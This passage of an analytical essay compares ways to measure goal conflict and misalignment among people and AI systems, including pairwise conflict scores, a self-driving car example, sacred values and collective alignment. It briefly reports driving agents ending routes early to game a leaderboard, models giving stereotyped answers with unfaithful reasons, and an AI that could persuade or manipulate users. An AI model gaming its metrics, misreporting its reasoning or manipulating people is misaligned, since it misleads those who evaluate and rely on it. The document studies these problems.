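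The spread of the pair scores distinguishes these two cases, since all six scores are 0.5 for the heating schedules and either 0 or 1 for the recordings. It does not distinguish a group with a lone dissenter from a group with one person who has no goal, because both have three pairs at 1 and three at 0. Telling those groups apart requires knowing who is in each pair, since the dissenter is in all three conflicts and the person without a goal is in none.

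Agreement limited to some areas is lost at a different step, when the area scores are averaged. Kierans and colleagues consider it a strength of their model that two agents can be closely aligned in one area and far apart in others, which they call "strange bedfellows". The separate area scores preserve this pattern, but two housemates who clash over the spare room and agree on heating have an overall score of 0.5, the same as a pair with half-compatible goals in both areas.

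### Mixed feelings and missing goals

Partial agreement can also occur within one person. Kierans and colleagues, for example, split the dilemma of a dieter tempted by a cookie into two areas, sugar and enjoyment. They add that combining the two preferences according to their weights could give a final "judgment" on whether to eat the cookie.

The choice between these treatments affects the score. Suppose the person gives sugar a weight of 0.7 and enjoyment 0.6, and a kitchen assistant wants to serve the cookie with a weight of 1. With separate areas, they conflict fully on sugar, which scores √0.7, or 0.84, and agree on enjoyment, which scores 0, so the average is 0.42. With a single area, the person's overall judgment is to refuse the cookie, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. Kierans and colleagues do not specify the weight of that judgment. If it is the full 0.7, the pair scores 0.84. If it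 is only the difference, 0.1, the pair scores 0.32.

Splitting the area also removes the person's own dilemma from the measure. The model only compares different agents within the same area, so it doesn't measure conflict within one agent or between areas. Someone who is torn can therefore get the same score as someone who is content.

Kierans and colleagues note an exception to the rule that an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody. An agent that aims to persuade others wants them to acquire a goal, which they may not welcome. One solution Kierans and colleagues propose is to allow a conflict value above 0 between having no goal and having the goal of persuading others. This does not work in the weighted model without another change, because an agent without a goal has a weight of 0, so the pair score is 0 whatever the conflict value.

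Their other proposal works better. It adds goals about which goals people hold, such as "Mind my own business" or "Intervene only if I know the people involved". A shopper with no opinion on garden lights could then still strongly want to be left alone, and a recommender that pushed garden lights would conflict with that goal. Kierans and colleagues left persuasion out of their experiments because they consider it irrelevant to most cases. That seems too optimistic for recommender systems and chatbots. If an AI talks the 1,000 people in the headcount example into adopting its goal, the score falls to 0 whether the AI used good arguments or manipulation.

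### Whether agents mean the same thing by an issue

All of these scores assume that agents who give the same answer understand the issue in the same way. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to disagree. People can reach different judgments ("divergence"), or they can represent the issue differently, with different concepts and beliefs about what causes what ("misalignment"). Kierans and colleagues use "misalignment" in a different sense.

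Galileo and Pope Urban VIII disagreed about whether the Sun or the Earth was the centre of the universe. Early Sun-centred and Earth-centred models made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky, so someone who asked the two men only about the date of the next eclipse would have concluded that they agreed.

Two people may both believe that vaccines come from scientific research and still disagree about making them mandatory, because only one of them trusts researchers. Two others may both support a mandate even though one credits scientists with the vaccines and the other credits companies, as long as each trusts the group they credit. The pairwise conflict model would give these two supporters a conflict value of 0. That value is correct for the mandate today, but a scandal at a drug company could weaken the support of the one who credits companies without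 affecting the other's.

Word meanings vary more than people expect. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023 draft) cites an analysis by Marti and colleagues that found 10 to 30 variants of common concepts, even for simple categories such as animals. Neuroscience News' *Why We Disagree So Often* reports that two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree in their answers, and that political words were far less likely than animal words to have a single meaning. Mira and Jonas might both say in a survey that they want "privacy" in the flat, when she means that nobody stores her voice and he means that nobody outside the flat hears his.

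Differing representations also affect how people's beliefs change in response to testimony. Oktar and colleagues describe two people who hear the same source argue that humans are changing the climate. If one assumes that the source is usually right and the other that it is usually wrong, their beliefs move in opposite directions, and more testimony drives them further apart. An information campaign could therefore raise an area's misalignment score.

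One worry about AI systems is that training may align their answers with people's but little else. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their output, which rewards answers close to human judgments. Oktar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues swapped only the race and gender of two suspects in ambiguous crime stories. The models consistently picked the suspect from the stereotyped group and gave irrelevant details as reasons, even though training had taught such models to denounce racism. A questionnaire about racism would have put the person–AI part of the misalignment near 0.

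One answer from each agent is enough to estimate a difference in judgment, but comparing how agents represent an issue requires answers about a range of cases. The usual method is to have each agent rate the similarity of many pairs of items and then correlate the ratings between agents. For privacy, the items could be a dozen situations, including a stored recording, a shared recording and a guest who overhears. If the ratings do not match, the agents are probably answering different questions, and a conflict value based on their one-word answers means little.

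## How an overall score hides conflict on high-stakes issues

A low overall score can mean mild conflict on every issue or severe conflict on one. The self-driving car example from the pairwise conflict model has one vital issue and several minor ones, so it is a good test of how much conflict an average can hide and whether another rule would hide less.

### A car and a pedestrian

The example comes from CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving software. In the scenario Kierans and colleagues chose, something unexpected, which they assume is a pedestrian, appears on the road and the car must brake or swerve. Their eight issue areas correspond to kinds of infraction the leaderboard penalises. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the car's score by a coefficient, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.80 for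 running a stop sign. Kierans and colleagues subtract each coefficient from 1 to get the car's weight for that issue, so a harsher penalty gives a higher weight. They estimated the pedestrian's weights themselves, assuming that a pedestrian mostly cares about not being hit.

| Issue area | Car's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Pair score if goals exclude each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
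| Hitting another vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Getting blocked for four minutes | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Driving too slowly | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.21** |

The last column sets every conflict value to 1, as if the two agents wanted opposite things in all eight areas. This is a test of the arithmetic and does not describe a real car, whose penalties push it to avoid collisions. The overall score is still only 0.21.

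If the car and the pedestrian agree on everything except whether the car may hit the pedestrian, that area still scores 0.70 and the other seven score 0. The overall score is then 0.70 ÷ 8, or 0.09. The shopping case also scored 0.09 for groceries, where everyone was reasonably content. Kierans and colleagues attribute the low overall scores in the driving example to its many areas with low weights.

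This matters most if developers use the score as a target, and a 2024 preprint of the paper proposes the model as a possible "optimization function". Suppose the two agents start in conflict in all eight areas, which gives a score of 0.21. Settling the seven minor conflicts would lower the score to 0.09, while settling only the one over hitting pedestrians would lower it to 0.12. A developer who could do only one of these and looked only at the overall score would settle the minor conflicts and leave the one over hitting pedestrians unresolved.

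### Minor issues and movable boundaries

Harmless areas dilute the overall score, as lighting and music did in the flat. Adding ten more would lower the score for the car and the pedestrian from 0.09 to 0.04.

Adding another conflict can also lower the score. With hitting pedestrians as the only area, the two agents score 0.70. If an observer then adds driving speed, on which they also disagree completely but which the pedestrian hardly cares about, that area scores only 0.05. The overall score is the mean of the two, so it almost halves, to 0.38.

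The speed example shows a gap in Kierans and colleagues' argument that weighting the areas again would count importance twice. The weights affect the sum but not the divisor, so an area that matters very little adds almost nothing to the sum but still counts as a whole area in the divisor. An ordinary weighted average avoids this by dividing by the total of the weights, and it counts importance only once.

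The overall score also depends on how an observer divides issues into areas, which can reflect manipulation or just different habits of sorting. If the only conflict is still over hitting pedestrians, the original eight areas give a score of 0.09. An observer could split the pedestrian area into collisions at crossings, on the open road and on the pavement, each with the same weights and total conflict as the original area. That would make ten areas, three of them at 0.70, and raise the overall score to 0.21. Another observer could keep the pedestrian area whole and merge the seven others into one called "traffic rules and property", which would leave two areas and a score of 0.35.

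Leaving out an area can do as much harm as adding one. In the preprint, Kierans and colleagues also describe an online forum with an American user, an Italian user and a language model as moderator. The users disagree about gun control and agree about immigration. The moderator, trained mostly on American text, misclassifies the Italian's ordinary views on guns as extreme and blocks the posts. Kierans and colleagues include participation in the forum as a third area, where the Italian user has the most to lose. Someone who listed only the two political topics would record the disagreement about guns but miss that the Italian user's posts were being blocked.

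Kierans and colleagues consider limiting padding by including only conditions of the world that meaningfully affect the agents' goals. This rule would exclude the movement of every speck of dust, but they concede that predicting which conditions affect a goal is no easier than the original problem. The rule would also still include stop signs and slow driving, since both agents care about these a little.

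### When only one side cares

Averaging over areas dilutes a conflict, but it can also disappear earlier, in the score for a single pair of agents, if one of them barely cares about the issue. If their goals are mutually exclusive and their weights are 1 and 0.01, the geometric mean of the weights gives a pair score of 0.1, while an ordinary average would give 0.505.

Kierans and colleagues accept that a weight of 0 removes the conflict. Two versions of the privacy dispute in the flat show when a low score is right and when it is not. In the first, suppose a neighbour with a weight of 0.01 thinks people should let their devices keep recordings, while Mira, with a weight of 0.9, wants hers deleted. Their pair score is 0.09, which seems fair because the neighbour has no say over the assistant and won't argue. An ordinary average would give 0.46, overstating Mira's conflict with someone she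 may never speak to.

Now suppose that the manufacturer lowers the assistant's weight for recordings from 0.5 to 0.01, but the assistant still stores every word Mira says by default. Its pair score with her drops from 0.67 to 0.09. The assistant now has the same weight and score as the neighbour, but only the assistant controls what happens to the recordings. The model doesn't account for this difference, so neither kind of mean can get both cases right.

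The car's weights come from penalties, so a designer who cut the penalty for hitting people almost to nothing would reduce the car's weight to, say, 0.01. If the conflict value stayed at 1, the pair score would fall from 0.70 to 0.10, and the car would look better aligned with the pedestrian even though it had become more careless.

The 2024 preprint had a similar problem for a different reason. Both agents had the same goal, to avoid the collision, so the score should have been 0. But Kierans and colleagues removed the conflict value from the formula because the goals were the same, and used the ordinary average of the two weights instead. The preprint gave the pedestrian a weight of 0.90 for collisions with pedestrians, so the score was (0.50 + 0.90) ÷ 2, or 0.70. (The published weights and the geometric mean happen to give the same figure.) With the preprint's formula, a car and a pedestrian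 who both gave the highest possible weight to avoiding the collision would score 1, total misalignment, although they agreed about the goal and its importance.

The preprint's overall misalignment score for the eight areas was 0.254. Kierans and colleagues noticed that the car could lower this score by giving less importance to collisions with other vehicles, which would probably cause more accidents. They did not regard this as a failure of the model, because the pedestrian does care less about those collisions, and they recommended aligning the car with many stakeholders, including its passengers and other drivers. Adding passengers brings in people who care about crashes between vehicles, but it does not help the pedestrian, who was already in the population. Under the preprint's formula, a car that gave no importance to pedestrians would have scored 0.45 with that pedestrian, which is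 better than the 0.70 scored by a car that gave them some.

A directional score would handle these cases more directly by multiplying each pair's conflict value by each agent's weight separately and keeping both results. Mira and the careless assistant would then score 0.9 on her side and 0.01 on its side, which shows who stands to lose. However, this method would produce twice as many numbers, and the measure would no longer be symmetric. One would still have to find out whether the agent with little at stake can affect the other, since the neighbour would get the same pair of numbers.

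### Whether the same people clash every time

In a larger group, the overall score also leaves out whether different issues divide people along the same lines. *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with eight people who each wear a green or purple tie, shirt and pair of trousers. For each item, four people choose green and four choose purple. These splits can coincide, with four people wearing all green and four all purple, or they can cross-cut, with each person wearing a different one of the eight possible outfits.

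If we treat the colours as mutually exclusive goals with weights of 1, each item gives 4 × 4 = 16 conflicting pairs out of 28. Every area score and the overall score are therefore 0.57 in both versions. The results are very different if we count the issues on which each pair conflicts.

| Issues on which a pair conflicts | Pairs when splits coincide | Pairs when splits cross-cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
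| One | 0 | 12 |
| Two | 0 | 12 |
| All three | 16 | 4 |
| **Overall score** | **0.57** | **0.57** |

When the splits coincide, everyone has three complete allies and four complete opponents. If the splits cross-cut instead, everyone has exactly one complete opponent and shares at least one preference with each of the other six. The two groups have identical area scores, so no rule based only on those scores can distinguish them, whether it takes the maximum, the plain mean or any weighted mean.

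Checking whether issues go together two at a time is an improvement, but it can still miss the pattern. Iannucci and colleagues construct two groups of ten people with three issues. Any two issues are associated to the same degree in both groups, but all three together break one group into more factions than the other. They therefore compare each issue with all the others at once. Their method sorts people into "consensus groups", whose members agree on every issue, and then calculates:

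multiway alignment = (1/k) × Σ S(Tᵢ, C of all the other issues)

Here k is the number of issues, Tᵢ is the division of people on issue i, C is the set of consensus groups formed by the remaining issues, and S measures how similar Tᵢ and C are. The measure used for S is mutual information, which is how much a person's position on one issue reveals about their positions on the rest. It is highest for the coinciding outfits, where you can predict the rest of an outfit from a green tie, and 0 for the cross-cutting ones, where knowing the tie doesn't help. The result is also compared with the alignment that chance alone would produce.

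Multiway alignment complements a conflict score but cannot replace it, because its formula has no weights or degrees of conflict. Three trivial questions that divide a group along the same line count as much as three grave ones. But it detects changes that the overall score would miss, since a population's splits can line up without any single issue becoming more divisive. In surveys from the American National Election Studies, Iannucci and colleagues found that multiway alignment had risen consistently and that party identification had become more important to it.

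Some evidence links the pattern of splits to violence. Using data from more than 100 countries, Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to break out where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. They argue that rebel leaders in such societies have more trouble recruiting, because fewer potential fighters identify with nationalist goals, and more trouble communicating with and controlling their own group. The study compares countries and looks at the groups people belong to, which may not match their goals on particular issues. Still, such a large difference is a strong reason to report how the splits overlap.

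*What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) examined five dimensions of political attitudes in 155 countries. How important people considered an issue, how divided they were on it, and how closely that division followed party lines went together for only one dimension, social liberalism. On economic questions, countries where people named the economy as an important issue tended to be slightly more divided about it (a correlation of 0.27) but less sorted by party (−0.41). A single figure therefore can't represent importance, division and sorting, and an observer has to measure each separately.

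### Values that people refuse to trade

Averaging over areas assumes that agreement on one issue can make up for conflict on another. Some people reject such trade-offs for values they hold sacred, which need not be religious. A person may believe that no benefit could justify giving up land, a right or a principle.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people respond to a trade of this kind. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All participants opposed the compromise, and some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, also said that no benefit to their people could justify it. The absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

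Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In the first version for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in exchange for peace. The second added a material benefit by having the United States pay Israel a billion dollars a year for 100 years. The third instead added a symbolic concession by having Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

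The offer of money made people who opposed the compromise, but did not hold the issue sacred, less angry and less supportive of violent opposition. Among settlers, refugees and students alike, the added benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. In some versions, the benefit was a life free of violence instead of money. Symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' opposition. The odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half among absolutist students, and the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters among absolutist settlers.

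In the second version, land is an area with total conflict and weights of 1, so it scores 1. The payment adds an area in which nobody objects to the other side's goal, which lowers the average to 0.5. But opposition among absolutists went up, so the overall score would have moved in the wrong direction for the people who were hardest to satisfy. The score is still defensible as a description, because the model measures how compatible goals are and doesn't predict how people will receive an offer. That defence doesn't help someone who uses the score to choose between packages of policies or between designs of an AI system, because choosing a package means trading one area against another.

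Giving sacred values a very large weight would not solve this. The highest weight in the pairwise conflict model is 1, so an absolutist would get the same weight as anyone else who cared a great deal. Removing the upper limit would misrepresent the evidence, since Ginges and colleagues say that sacred values need not have infinite value. People do weigh sacred values against one another, as the response to symbolic concessions suggests, but the absolutists refused to trade them for something of a different kind.

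The order in which people deal with issues may also matter. Negotiators often begin with the easy issues and leave the hardest for last, which makes sense if each agreement reduces the total conflict independently of the others. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, argue that leaving sacred issues until last can block compromise even on the mundane ones. If they are right, adding up separate scores for each issue misses how conflict over one affects the rest.

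It is less certain how common such refusals are and how long they last. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on the will to fight, concludes that attempts to buy off committed extremists could well backfire, but accepts that calculation also plays a large part in competition for power and resources. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* reviews brain-imaging studies in which people showed less activity in regions associated with weighing costs and benefits when they considered fighting for sacred values. It warns that the two most direct studies selected participants for their extreme views, which limits what the results show about other people.

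Some refusals also weaken when the party refusing has no good alternative to a deal. *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which 212 business students played either a logging company or a Native American tribe that regarded the company's forest as sacred. They negotiated over issues such as how many groves the company would cut and how many educational facilities it would pay for. A focus on sacred issues led to more deadlocks and worse joint results, but only when both sides believed they had a strong alternative to a deal. Tenbrunsel and colleagues call issues "pseudo-sacred" when their effect depends on the alternatives in this way, and add that a claim of sacredness can also be a bargaining tactic.

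The two sets of experiments tested different situations, so their results don't directly conflict. The students acted out values assigned to them in a classroom exercise, while the settlers and refugees answered questions about their own homes. But the settlers and refugees only said how they would react, whereas the students negotiated and faced the consequences, though only in a game. Together, the experiments suggest that a measure should record refusals to trade separately from weights, and should not treat a refusal as certain to hold in all circumstances.

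### Other ways to combine the scores

There are several alternatives to the plain mean. The table shows their results for the car and the pedestrian, first with total conflict in all eight areas and then with conflict only over hitting pedestrians.

| Rule | Conflict in all eight areas | Conflict over hitting pedestrians only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Mean normalised by the weights | 1.00 | 0.41 |
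| Power mean, exponent 2 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Power mean, exponent 4 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The weight-normalised mean divides the sum of the pair scores by the sum of the combined weights:

normalised score = Σ [c × √(w₁ × w₂)] ÷ Σ √(w₁ × w₂), summing over the areas

Hitting pedestrians accounts for 0.70 of a total combined weight of 1.70, so the score is 0.41. Adding areas that neither agent cares about doesn't change the score, because they add nothing to either sum. Two agents who disagree completely about everything score 1 whether there are two areas or ten, so the rule also passes the test that led Kierans and colleagues to reject giving each agent a total weight of 1 to divide among the areas.

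This rule ignores the absolute level of concern. Two people who disagree about everything score 1 whether they care intensely or give every issue a weight of 0.01. Agreement on other important issues can also still dilute a conflict. If the car and the pedestrian agreed on three more issues that mattered as much to them as collisions with pedestrians, the score would drop from 0.41 to 0.18. The score also still depends on how issues are divided. Splitting collisions with pedestrians into three issues would raise it from 0.41 to 0.68.

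A power mean raises each area score to an exponent p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. An exponent of 1 gives the plain mean. Higher exponents give more influence to the largest scores, and the result approaches the maximum as p grows. The power mean is therefore a compromise between the mean and the maximum, with little to guide the choice of exponent. With an exponent of 4, conflict in one area and conflict in all eight already give the same score to two decimal places. An exponent of 2 still distinguishes them, but adding areas without conflict dilutes the score, though more slowly than with the plain mean. A list of 100 areas with a single conflict at 0.70 would score 0.07 overall.

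Taking the maximum prevents harmless areas from diluting the score, and dividing an area into equal parts doesn't change the result. But the maximum ignores everything except the worst conflict, so a pair with one severe conflict scores the same as a pair with eight. In a population, one must also choose whether to take the maximum over areas or over pairs. The highest area score can still be low when only a few pairs are in conflict, as with one car among 999 pedestrians. The highest pair score avoids this, but in a country of millions some pair will be in total conflict over nearly anything, so the maximum would be close to 1 everywhere. It also depends on a single pair of weights, which may be wrong. Averaging the worst 5% of pairs would be steadier, though it brings back a choice of cutoff.

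The CARLA leaderboard, which supplied the car's weights, uses another rule. Version 2.0 multiplied the penalties together and then by the percentage of the route the car had completed. One collision with a pedestrian halved the score, and a clean record elsewhere could not dilute that penalty. But because the penalties compounded, competitors could sometimes raise a car's score by having it stop early. A car that hit one pedestrian in each quarter of the route would score 12.5 out of 100 if it stopped after the first quarter and 6.25 if it finished.

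CARLA announced that participants had learned to end the simulation partway along the route, because driving on risked losing more points to penalties than it earned. It said the rule would change in March 2025. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 + the weighted sum of infractions), where a collision with a pedestrian has a weight of 1.0. The first such collision still halves the score, but later ones reduce it by less. The same car would now score 12.5 after one quarter of the route and 20 at the end, so it would do better to finish. However, a car that hits four pedestrians on a complete route now gets more than three times its old score.

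None of these rules can reveal a one-sided conflict, because its pair score is already low before the areas are combined. If the car's weight for hitting pedestrians fell to 0.01, the maximum across the eight areas would drop from 0.70 to 0.24, and the conflict over hitting other vehicles would appear to be the worst.

The full table of area and pair scores loses the least information. It shows which issue is in conflict, who is on each side and whether the same pairs clash repeatedly. To show one-sided stakes, it has to include the conflict values and both agents' weights as well as their product. But a thousand agents and eight areas produce almost four million pair scores, which is too many to read, and any summary has to leave something out. A household or shop with three agents and two areas has only six pair scores, so there is little reason to report anything shorter.

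For larger populations, researchers can use a separate threshold for vital issues alongside the average. Before measuring, they list the areas where no amount of agreement elsewhere can compensate for conflict, and then they report every conflict in those areas that exceeds a set limit. The limit should apply to the conflict value and the affected person's weight, not to the pair score. A rule that reported any conflict value above 0.5 where the person's weight was above 0.9 would include the conflict with the car whether the car's own weight was 0.50 or 0.01. No average can represent a refusal to trade one issue for another as well as this rule would.

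A threshold reduces degrees of conflict to two categories, so values of 0.49 and 0.51 are treated differently although they are practically the same. Somebody also has to decide which issues are vital, and the negotiation experiments by Tenbrunsel and colleagues give reason not to rely only on what the parties declare. People have a reason to call an issue sacred if they know that doing so gives them a veto. Even sincere vetoes can conflict. If Mira could not accept the assistant keeping her voice and Jonas could not accept it deleting his routines, the rule would flag every available setting, and the flatmates would need another way to choose one.

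## Measures based on outcomes and on reaching agreement

Under the assistant's factory settings, each flatmate gets their way only on the issue that matters less to them. Mira gets her way on heating, which she weights at 0.3, against 0.9 for privacy. Jonas gets his way on privacy, which he weights at 0.2, against 0.4 for heating. Both would be better off if Jonas set the temperature and Mira decided about the recordings. The weighted share of issues on which Mira gets her way would rise from 25% to 75%, and Jonas's would rise from 33% to 67%.

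The pairwise conflict model compares only what agents want, so the conflict score between two agents stays the same even if what they get changes. Other researchers base their measures on the outcomes a group can reach, or on the effort it would take to reach agreement.

### Trading one issue for another

Suppose two parties want opposite things on two issues, so both conflict values are 1. The first party's weights are 1 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.1 and 1. The geometric mean of the weights is 0.316 on each issue, so the overall score is also 0.316. If each party gets its way on the issue it values more, each wins 1 out of a total weight of 1.1, or 91% of what it wants.

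Now suppose that all four weights are 0.316. The overall score is the same, but the parties have much less to gain from a trade.

| Priorities | First party's weights | Second party's weights | Overall score | What each gets by winning one issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.316 | 91% |
| The same | 0.316 and 0.316 | 0.316 and 0.316 | 0.316 | 50% |

The separate area scores don't distinguish the two pairs either, since all of them are 0.316. Only the weights show that the first pair can trade. An ordinary average of the weights would distinguish the pairs, but it would give the higher conflict score (0.55) to the pair that can settle most of its dispute.

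The example assumes that winning one issue is worth the same to a party whatever happens on the other, and that both parties are willing to trade. The absolutists in the experiments by Ginges and colleagues were unwilling to trade, at least for money, so they would not reach the 91% in practice.

### Distance from the group's welfare

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who each hand their decisions to an AI system, which then interacts with the other people's systems. In the paper's main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 for the motorway or 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront.

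The *ideal welfare* is the average payoff if every player could have their favourite outcome at once. Here it is 6, since each driver would like the motorway to themselves. The *maximal welfare* is the highest average payoff any possible outcome gives, which is 4, with one car on each road. The gap of 2 arises because the drivers' preferences cannot all be satisfied together. A self-interested driver does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so two such drivers both take it and get 3 each. This failure to cooperate lowers the average by another 1.

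For the traders in the table, maximal welfare is 91% of the ideal when their priorities differ and 50% when their priorities are the same. The pairwise conflict model has no equivalent of either quantity.

Collective alignment measures how close each player's preferences are to the welfare of the whole group. The calculation begins with a list of every possible outcome and each player's utility for it, meaning how much the player values that outcome. One player's utilities may run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 100 even if they have the same preferences. To make them comparable, one subtracts the player's average utility and divides by the size of what is left:

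normalised utility of player i = (uᵢ − cᵢ) ÷ mᵢ

Here uᵢ is the player's list of utilities, cᵢ is the average of those utilities, and mᵢ is the strength of the player's preferences. With the Euclidean norm, which Sourbut and colleagues used in their experiments, mᵢ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each utility and the average. A player who is indifferent between all outcomes has a strength of 0.

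The group's welfare is the sum of the players' utilities after subtracting their averages, divided by the sum of their strengths:

group welfare = Σ (uᵢ − cᵢ) ÷ Σ mᵢ

Collective alignment is then:

collective alignment = 1 − Σ [mᵢ ÷ (m₁ + … + mₙ)] × distance between group welfare and player i's normalised utility

The formula compares each player with an imaginary player whose only aim is the group's welfare. Preference strength has the same role as weights in the pairwise conflict model, so a player with strong preferences counts for more. The scale is also reversed, with 1 meaning complete alignment.

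Three cases with two players show how the formula behaves.

| Preferences | First player's distance from group welfare | Second player's distance | Collective alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposed, equal strength | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposed, strengths ten to one | 0.18 | 1.82 | 0.67 |

When the preferences are identical, group welfare matches both players' utilities. Opposed preferences of equal strength cancel out, so group welfare is the same for every outcome and each player is at a distance of 1 from it. In the third case, call the strong player's normalised utility v and the weak player's −v. Group welfare is (10v − v) ÷ 11, or 0.82v, which is close to the strong player's utility. The weighted distance is 10/11 × 0.18 + 1/11 × 1.82, or 0.33, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.67.

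The two players in the third case disagree about every outcome as completely as those in the second. For two opposed players, one r times as strong as the other, the formula simplifies to ((r − 1) ÷ (r + 1))², which is 0.96 when r is 100. We can therefore infer very little from a high score about how a weak party will fare.

This may be reasonable if strength reflects what each player stands to gain or lose, for instance when one person's livelihood is at stake and the other faces a slight inconvenience. It is harder to defend for AI systems, because a developer could multiply all of a system's utilities by ten without changing any choice the system makes on its own. If the system and its opponent had been equally strong, this would raise their collective alignment from 0 to 0.67. Reporting each player's distance beside the score would expose the problem, since the weak player's distance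 is 1.82, close to the maximum of 2.

Collective alignment, like the weight-normalised mean, does not depend on the absolute level of concern, so two people with opposed and equally strong preferences score 0 however much they care.

Collective alignment does detect the opportunity to trade. For the two parties and two issues above, there are four possible outcomes, depending on who wins each issue. Collective alignment is 0.23 when priorities differ and 0 when they are the same. But 0.23 seems low for two parties who can each get 91% of what they want. If each party cared about only one issue, and not the same one, both could get everything they want, but the score would still be only 0.29. This is because the formula covers every possible outcome, including bad ones in which each party wins the issue that matters only to the other.

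### High alignment with poor results

Sourbut and colleagues prove a limit on how far maximal welfare can fall below the ideal:

ideal welfare − maximal welfare ≤ K × average strength × (1 − collective alignment)

K depends on how one measures distance and is 1 for the Euclidean norm. If collective alignment is 1, the right-hand side is 0, so some outcome gives every player its favourite result. For lower scores, the formula gives an upper bound on the gap, and this bound can be far above the true value. For both pairs of traders, the bound is 71% of ideal welfare, although the actual gaps are 9% and 50%.

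The limit concerns what players could achieve, and they may do much worse. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with the Traveller's Dilemma. In a common version, an airline has lost two identical suitcases, and each owner claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. The airline pays both owners the lower claim, but adds $2 for the owner who made it and takes $2 from the other. If both claim $100, both get $100. But either could claim $99 and get $101, so the other would do better with $98, and so on. The only pair of claims that neither owner has a reason to change is $2 each.

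The two owners want nearly the same thing, since both do well when both claims are high. Their collective alignment is 0.92, yet each ends up with $2 instead of $100. If they can claim up to $1,000, collective alignment rises to 0.99 and they lose 99.8% of what they could have had. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible claims grows, both collective alignment and the share of welfare lost approach 1. This happens even when the players are AI systems that each want exactly what their owner wants and make no mistakes.

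The proof assumes that players follow the reasoning to its end and cannot make binding promises. Real players might stop early or agree on $100. A score based only on preferences cannot show whether players have ways to avoid the loss from selfish play, such as communication, commitments or social norms. Sourbut and colleagues therefore measure *collective capabilities* separately, as how much of that loss the players avoid.

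Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the welfare people lose when AI systems act for them. One part of the bound depends on how far each system's preferences differ from its user's, another on how well the systems choose and cooperate, and the last on what Sourbut and colleagues call calibration. Suppose one system bargains for Mira and another for Jonas, and each ranks all outcomes as its user does. If Jonas's system states his preferences on a scale ten times too large, the two systems can cooperate perfectly and still settle on a deal that favours him too much. Neither flatmate could gain without the other losing, but their combined welfare might be lower than under another deal. Weights that don't mean the same thing for every agent cause a similar problem in the pairwise conflict model.

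Sourbut and colleagues checked these results on randomly generated games. They drew each person's utilities at random, adjusted them to produce a chosen level of collective alignment, and then created an AI system for each person that agreed with that person to a chosen degree. In the main experiment, they varied one of their four measures (two of alignment and two of capabilities) while holding the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each and recorded the people's average welfare.

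Welfare rose with all four measures. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, and collective alignment set an upper limit on welfare even when everything else went well. Sourbut and colleagues attribute the greater importance of alignment to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. They repeated the exercise with up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures held at values from 0 to 1. The general pattern held, but the theoretical limits became looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

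These games confirm how the quantities relate when someone knows all the utilities. They are less informative about weak parties, because the strengths of people's preferences ranged only from 0.5 to 1.5. The strongest person could be at most three times as strong as the weakest, compared with ten times in the example above. The experiments also left out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random between options.

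In practice, an observer would have to estimate the measures from a limited record of what players did and how they valued the results. Sourbut and colleagues tried this on 100 random games of various sizes and found alignment far easier to estimate than capabilities. An observer can judge a player's capabilities only by comparing its results with those it could have had, and a player with fixed abilities may never produce the better or worse results this requires.

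### The cost of reaching agreement

Another way to measure misalignment is by how much communication it would take to remove it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, both people and AI systems, who have to agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. For each objective, a function f assigns a value from 0 to 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k:

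Pr( |Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

E is an agent's expectation of f given what it knows, ε is the largest difference that still counts as agreement, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.05, two agents who expect 0.70 and 0.74 agree, while two who expect 0.70 and 0.80 do not.

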